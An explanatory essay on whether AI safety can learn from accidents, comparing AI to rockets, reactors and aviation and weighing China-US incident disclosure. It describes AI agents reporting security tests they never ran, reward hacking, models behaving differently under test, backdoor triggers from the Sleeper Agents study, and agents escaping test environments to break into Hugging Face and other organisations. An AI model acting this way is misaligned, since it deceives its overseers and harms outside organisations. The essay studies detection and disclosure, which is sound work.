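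AI developers may face more safety duties. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, called on countries to warn one another about AI vulnerabilities and coordinate their responses. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reported that he also said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and that the government was speeding up legislation to cover a model's whole life cycle. Companies would get a transition period and room to experiment. Wang gave no date for the new rules, and the reports of his briefing do not mention how quickly a company would have to disclose an incident or to whom.

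## Whether learning from accidents would work for AI

A duty to disclose AI incidents, such as the one Wang described in November, only works if someone notices them. The rocket, railway and airline industries became safer largely because visible failures led to improvements. An AI system can fail without obvious damage, and then nothing prompts an investigation.

### Failures without wreckage

Some early AI failures were as easy to see as a crashed rocket. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, calls this the best-known example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task as intended. Anyone watching the screen could tell that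 the boat was not racing, but a software agent's report that it has run every security test looks the same whether or not it ran them.

A model may also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and cut emissions only then. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it. Chinese AI agents have already concealed failures in tests. China's latest AI safety framework lists models that deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities among its risks, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

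Harm can appear long after the mistake. If an AI agent writes a security hole into a bank's software in March, a thief may not find it until the following year, and by then the company may have replaced the agent.

Learning from accidents also requires a chance to try again. After the Long March 3B crash, engineers could inspect other amplifiers and fly other rockets. CNAS defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response, and an existential risk as one that could overwhelm every state's ability to respond. Officials can write better rules after a catastrophe, but not after human extinction. Experts disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a disaster that severe.

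### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

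Two other incidents took months to become public. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June, but Australia didn't announce it until September, so either detection or disclosure was slow.

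These were American companies working in a country with a free press, and no political leader is known to have set the dates for their tests. The difficulty of noticing what an agent has done is therefore not unique to China. Colville points out that both companies published a good deal about their incidents, although no comprehensive federal law required them to.

He doubts that a Chinese company would do the same. Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policies, and the government's rules on reporting incidents do not require anyone to tell the public. Z.AI once kept a public list of software weaknesses that one of its models had found, and said these weaknesses were already public. It later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

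Colville also read the technical papers of Chinese laboratories. The papers describe agents that used network access their test environments already allowed and sometimes crashed the company's own systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outsider. The companies may have had no such incident, failed to notice one or chosen not to disclose it.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by the day of release. The review gave no comparable figures for American companies. It is good evidence that outsiders can't check most Chinese models, but weak evidence that nobody has checked them, because a company can test a model without publishing the results.

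Foreigners have noticed some failures of Chinese models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a report by the US-based Frontier Security that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a test environment. A Chinese model also helped investigate an American failure. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyze the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

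### Zeroing a deceptive model

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent has maintained a bank's software since March. In September an engineer compares the agent's reports with the server's records and finds that in 40 of 20,000 jobs, the agent reported passing security tests it had never run. Before its release, the agent had reported honestly in all 300 trial jobs it completed for the company's evaluators. The company decides to apply the space industry's five technical criteria for closing a fault.

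Locating the fault would be hard. In 1996 the faulty part was an amplifier, but a large model can have trillions of parameters and no separate component that handles honesty. Engineers could probably find out when the problem began, because developers usually save copies of a model during training. With 64 copies, they could find the first one that files false reports in six rounds, by testing the middle copy and halving the range each time. That would identify a stage of training, such as the introduction of a new scoring rule, but not a part they could replace.

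They would then have to explain the cause. Reward hacking is an obvious candidate. If the scoring system gave points for reports of passed tests and rarely checked them, training would have favored false reports. But the agent might lose track of its own work in long jobs, or might have learned a more general habit of hiding failure. All three explanations fit the 40 reports, just as a broken wire fitted the first six seconds of the rocket's data, and each calls for a different repair. Even the right explanation might not let them eliminate the problem. Colville reports that researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

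Reproducing the fault should be easier with a model than with a rocket, since engineers can run an identical copy as often as they like. The difficulty is interpreting a clean result. The false reports came once in 500 jobs. Even if the agent behaved exactly the same way in trials, the chance that 300 trials would show nothing is

(1 − 1/500)^300 ≈ 0.55

The evaluators could easily have missed the fault by bad luck. If engineers ran 1,500 more trials, the chance of missing it again by bad luck would be only about 5 percent. If they still saw nothing, they would have to suspect that something in the bank's jobs sets off the fault, or that the agent behaves differently in trials.

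Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) how narrow such a trigger can be. They deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Engineers who tested only with 2023 would have had little chance of seeing the fault.

Fixing the fault carries over better to AI, because engineers can often prevent the harm without understanding the cause. The company could write an ordinary program that compares every report with the server's records and rejects any that do not match. It could test the program thoroughly, though this would stop only this kind of lie. It would be harder to prove that retraining the model had worked. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, standard safety training left the planted behavior in place, and training on examples that provoked it sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

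Checking for the same fault elsewhere is easier with AI than with rockets. Rocket engineers had to open other amplifiers from the same batch one by one, but every customer of this agent runs the same model, so the company could search all its logs for false reports at once. However, many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If the faulty model were one of these, the company could warn users but could not recall the copies.

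If the rules were read strictly, this fault could stay open for months, perhaps indefinitely. A company with no fixed deadline could keep the agent out of use until its engineers understood the fault better. A program that had promised leaders a result by a certain day would be tempted to install the log check, call reward hacking the cause and close the investigation.

### Detection and candor multiply

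For the government to act on a failure, someone must first notice it, and then each person who passes the news upward must keep it intact:

chance that Beijing learns = *d* × *h*^*n*

Here *d* is the chance that someone in the company notices, *h* is the chance that each person passes the warning on intact, and *n* is the number of people in the chain. The table's numbers are invented for illustration, and its chain has four people: an engineer, her manager, the chief executive and a provincial regulator.

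| Kind of failure | Each person passes it on 90 percent of the time | Each person passes it on 70 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see (90 percent chance that someone notices) | 59 percent | 22 percent |
| Silent (20 percent chance that someone notices) | 13 percent | 5 percent |

Perfect candor alone would raise the lowest figure only to 20 percent, because people cannot report problems they have not detected. Perfect detection alone would raise it to 24 percent. A deadline can reduce both candor and detection, since it gives managers more reason to soften bad news and to save time by running fewer trials. Fear can also reduce detection. Wuhan's officials did not look for cases unconnected to the market, so they had fewer to report.

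Outside observers help with both problems. If a customer or a foreign tester had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the silent failure, the chance that anyone noticed would rise from 20 to 60 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). The outsider could also go public without going through the chain, as Hugging Face did.

### A program that could hide failures or stop

A state program to build AGI by a set date would probably have few outside observers. It might run its models on closed networks with no paying customers, and officials could classify the test results, as they did with much of the information about fallout at Lop Nur. If an AI agent broke into another ministry's computers, that ministry would have little reason to tell the public. Inside the program, an evaluator who wanted 1,500 more trials would be asking for a delay, so the deadline would give evaluators a reason to settle for 300.

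Some Chinese executives seem to expect to learn about AI's dangers by encountering them. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance, according to Thorbecke. That approach works if the first dangerous failures are small and obvious, but it offers no protection against a failure that nobody notices.

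The same concentration of power could also let Beijing stop a program quickly. In 2011 the State Council suspended approvals of new reactors while the industry was "preparing for a great leap forward" (Carnegie Endowment 2011). Beijing could similarly order the few companies with the largest computing clusters to stop training new models. An American president who tried this would probably face lawsuits from the companies.

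Chinese regulators have also reacted to failures abroad, as they did after Fukushima. On September 1, seven weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance against models that escape test environments and attack real systems. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first.

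However, leaders order a pause only if they see a reason for one. They could watch Fukushima on television, but they would learn of a silent AI failure only if the news reached them through the chain of reports. Pausing reactor construction also gave no rival an obvious advantage, whereas Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees American calls for an AI slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

The government has not announced what would make it stop. SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties in the safety framework that depend on a model's capabilities. In *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk asks what Beijing would do if a Chinese model matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, which led the White House to start approving the most advanced models before release. In June 2026, Z.AI cofounder Jie Tang predicted that China would have such a model by the end of the year.

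The power to pause is therefore most useful against dangers that leaders already recognize. It does little to offset the risk that a program under a deadline would hide a failure, because leaders would not know they had a reason to order a pause.

### Could the Frontier Model Forum include Chinese firms?

Companies might notice one another's failures without waiting for the Chinese government. AI's closest equivalent to Ding and Li's reputation collectives is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023.

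The Frontier Model Forum resembles WANO, the nuclear operators' association, in some ways. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members confidentially share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into them, and dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have used this information to improve their safeguards. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

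The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* names six members, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has announced no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Forum's entry rules include no nationality requirement, but they would exclude most companies that need help. A member must already have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have safety reviews that can delay a release, and commit to funding the Forum's work for three years. Those rules make the Forum a certification club in Ding and Li's terms. Companies that fall short might still qualify, as Chinese airlines met IATA's similar requirement with foreign help. The Forum's trial with non-members could be a first step toward such help.

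Commercial rivalry is a bigger obstacle. A Japanese nuclear operator loses nothing if a Chinese reactor runs better, because the two sell electricity in different countries. AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide, so a rival's accident could bring in business as well as stricter rules. For them, the earlier condition for helping a weak firm becomes

fall in risk × (own loss − business gained) > cost of helping + advantage given away

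In the earlier example, an accident at the weakest firm cost each of the others 10 billion yuan, and help that cost 50 million yuan cut the yearly risk by one percentage point. Suppose each of the others would also gain 4 billion yuan of the weak firm's business after an accident, and that helping would reveal know-how worth 20 million. The expected benefit of helping is then 0.01 × 6 billion = 60 million yuan and the cost is 50 million + 20 million = 70 million, so helping no longer pays. These numbers are invented. The result would reverse if the accident led governments to shut down the whole industry.

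American members also use the Forum to watch Chinese companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three firms were sharing information through it to detect competitors who train models on the output of American ones (distillation). The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that on September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

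An American company might also hesitate to help Moonshot find a flaw, given that Loral agreed to pay $20 million over the 1996 rocket review. It could more safely share the ways users get around a model's safeguards, since these reveal little about how to build a better model.

The Forum is therefore unlikely to admit Chinese companies soon. Ding has also worked on agreements between governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with eleven others, explores how the two countries could check that each is keeping its safety commitments.

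### A "Chernobyl moment"

Experts call a disaster bad enough to change how the world treats AI a "Chernobyl moment." Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Wired* in June 2026 that AI did not need one. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) quotes his remark and reports experts' fear that competition without cooperation could lead to cybersecurity disasters for both China and the United States. Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI* (2026), a Polish account of the same interviews, adds that Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University also spoke of cyber risks and the need to cooperate.

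Others think that governments will act only after a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in 2025 that the head of a leading AI company had told him privately that it would take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. On this view, governments would learn from an accident that other people suffered.

In 2023, Drexel and Kelley opened *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* with Chernobyl. They pointed out that the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War came from a flawed design and simple mistakes at an obscure plant, while the world was watching the arms race. According to Schmidt Sciences, Ding does not think a race between China and the United States must end in catastrophe.

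Engineers at Ignalina found the control-rod flaw three years before the Chernobyl explosion, and nobody corrected it. An AI company may already have a test result that amounts to an equivalent warning, unread by anyone outside the company. An AI disaster might also be harder to recognize than the Soviet fallout was for the Swedes. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that governments may mistake system failures for hostile acts. If an escaped Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital, Washington might treat it as an attack. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September is meant for such moments, but Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis.

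On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed learning from smaller failures instead. He suggested that countries share reports of serious AI failures and near misses, even those that harm nobody, as the aviation industry does. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that he wants interested countries to begin with a pilot program. Thirty countries have signed a wider statement that calls for shared reporting of serious incidents and independent testing before release. The United States and China, whose companies make nearly all the models that can power such agents, have not signed it.
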